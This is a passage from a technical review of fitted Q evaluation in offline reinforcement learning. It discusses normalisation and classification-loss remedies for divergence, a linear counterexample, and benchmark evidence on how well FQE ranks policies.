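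Layer normalisation is a simpler remedy. It rescales a hidden layer's activations for each input so that they have a fixed mean and spread. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that this limits the Q-values by the size of the layer's weights, even for actions outside the data. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), Gallici, Fellows and colleagues prove that layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large parameters can make TD converge without a target network, even with off-policy data and a nonlinear network. Their method also converged on Baird's example, where versions without the regularisation failed.

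We can see part of the reason in a linear model whose feature vectors all have the same length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $K(x',x)$ is at most $K(x,x)$, so an update at one pair never raises the estimate at the next pair by more than it raises the estimate at the pair itself. With several transitions, equal lengths are not enough to prevent divergence. Suppose the data contain the features $(0.995, 0.1)$ and $(0.995, -0.1)$ equally often, followed by $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ respectively. All four vectors have length 1, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ each FQE round multiplies the error in the second weight by 9.

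Normalisation can also make a method converge to wrong values. Scaling the chain's single feature to length 1 gives both states the same estimate, so FQE converges to the same inaccurate value as it did when we merged the two states.

Batch normalisation computes the mean and spread over a batch of inputs instead of over the activations for one input. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) describes CrossQ, an algorithm that uses batch normalisation in place of a target network and learns from fewer samples than a standard method. In *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), batch normalisation improved on the unnormalised baseline when one stage of training used stored averages, but made performance much worse when that stage used the current batch's statistics.

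Another approach normalises the values. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the mean of the current estimates from both the estimates and the targets, then divides both by the standard deviation of the estimates. This keeps the Bellman fixed point and, in the paper's experiments, stopped the values from growing. On the two-state chain, it would only slow the growth. With equal shares and a step size of 0.1, ordinary TD multiplies $\theta$ by about 400 million in 1,000 steps, while with this normalisation $\theta$ grows only from 1 to about 13. Dividing the loss by the variance makes the steps smaller as the estimates grow, but each step still moves $\theta$ away from zero, so it never stops growing.

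Several groups have replaced the squared loss. *Start Classifying* (2026) turns value regression into classification, using a method that Farebrother and co-authors proposed in 2024. The method divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network predicts a probability for each bin. The value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and a distribution centred on the target.

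As *XQC* (2025) points out, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to the prediction grows without limit as the error grows, while the gradient of the cross-entropy is bounded. The bins also keep every estimate within a fixed range, so the values cannot diverge to infinity, but they could still settle at the edge of the range, as FQE did on the chain when we limited $\theta$. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) found that cross-entropy losses can outperform the squared loss even with linear functions, so the benefit does not depend on a deep network. Their theory concerns the quality of the learned policy, for which they show that mean absolute error is a better objective than mean squared error.

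Most of these studies evaluate a method by its training curves or the policies it learns. Such results can show that a change keeps value estimates from exploding, but they are weak evidence that it would make FQE accurate for a fixed policy, because a policy can perform well with biased value estimates as long as the best actions still rank highest. They also don't show whether the change brings the network's function class closer to completeness.

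### Can FQE rank policies in practice?

FQE is well regarded partly because it has done well in direct comparisons with other evaluation methods. Fujimoto et al. cite 2021 benchmarks by Voloshin et al. and Fu et al. as examples of its success. More recent tests show that FQE's accuracy varies a lot between problems.

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, trained 90 policies offline on each of two Atari games and evaluated each policy with FQE on five data sets. They compared the estimates with the policies' true performance using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The correlation was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout. Ignoring ties, this means FQE put 56% of pairs in the right order on Seaquest and 51% on Breakout, compared with 50% for guessing.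 The correlation pools estimates from all five data sets, so differences between data sets may have lowered it.

A separate experiment tested policy selection directly, using a million transitions sampled for each game. Half were used to train candidate policies and the other half to choose among them. The experiment compared FQE with a method that estimates each candidate's Bellman error by fitting a second network to its temporal-difference errors. That regression has fixed targets, so the second network's size can be chosen using ordinary validation data, whereas the size of FQE's network cannot. Neither method, nor a combination of the two, consistently beat choosing a policy at random.

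On the much simpler Cartpole and Acrobot tasks, FQE chose well when the data covered all the candidate policies and included about 1,000 episodes. When it failed, it had often greatly overestimated the value of one candidate. Using FQE to shortlist ten policies and the Bellman error to choose among them gave consistently good results.

Liu and colleagues suggest that poor coverage may explain the Atari results, because they could not control which actions the data included. Incomplete function classes could produce the same failures. One could tell the two explanations apart by adding transitions from the target policies, as Chang and colleagues did for their learned features, and checking whether the errors persist.
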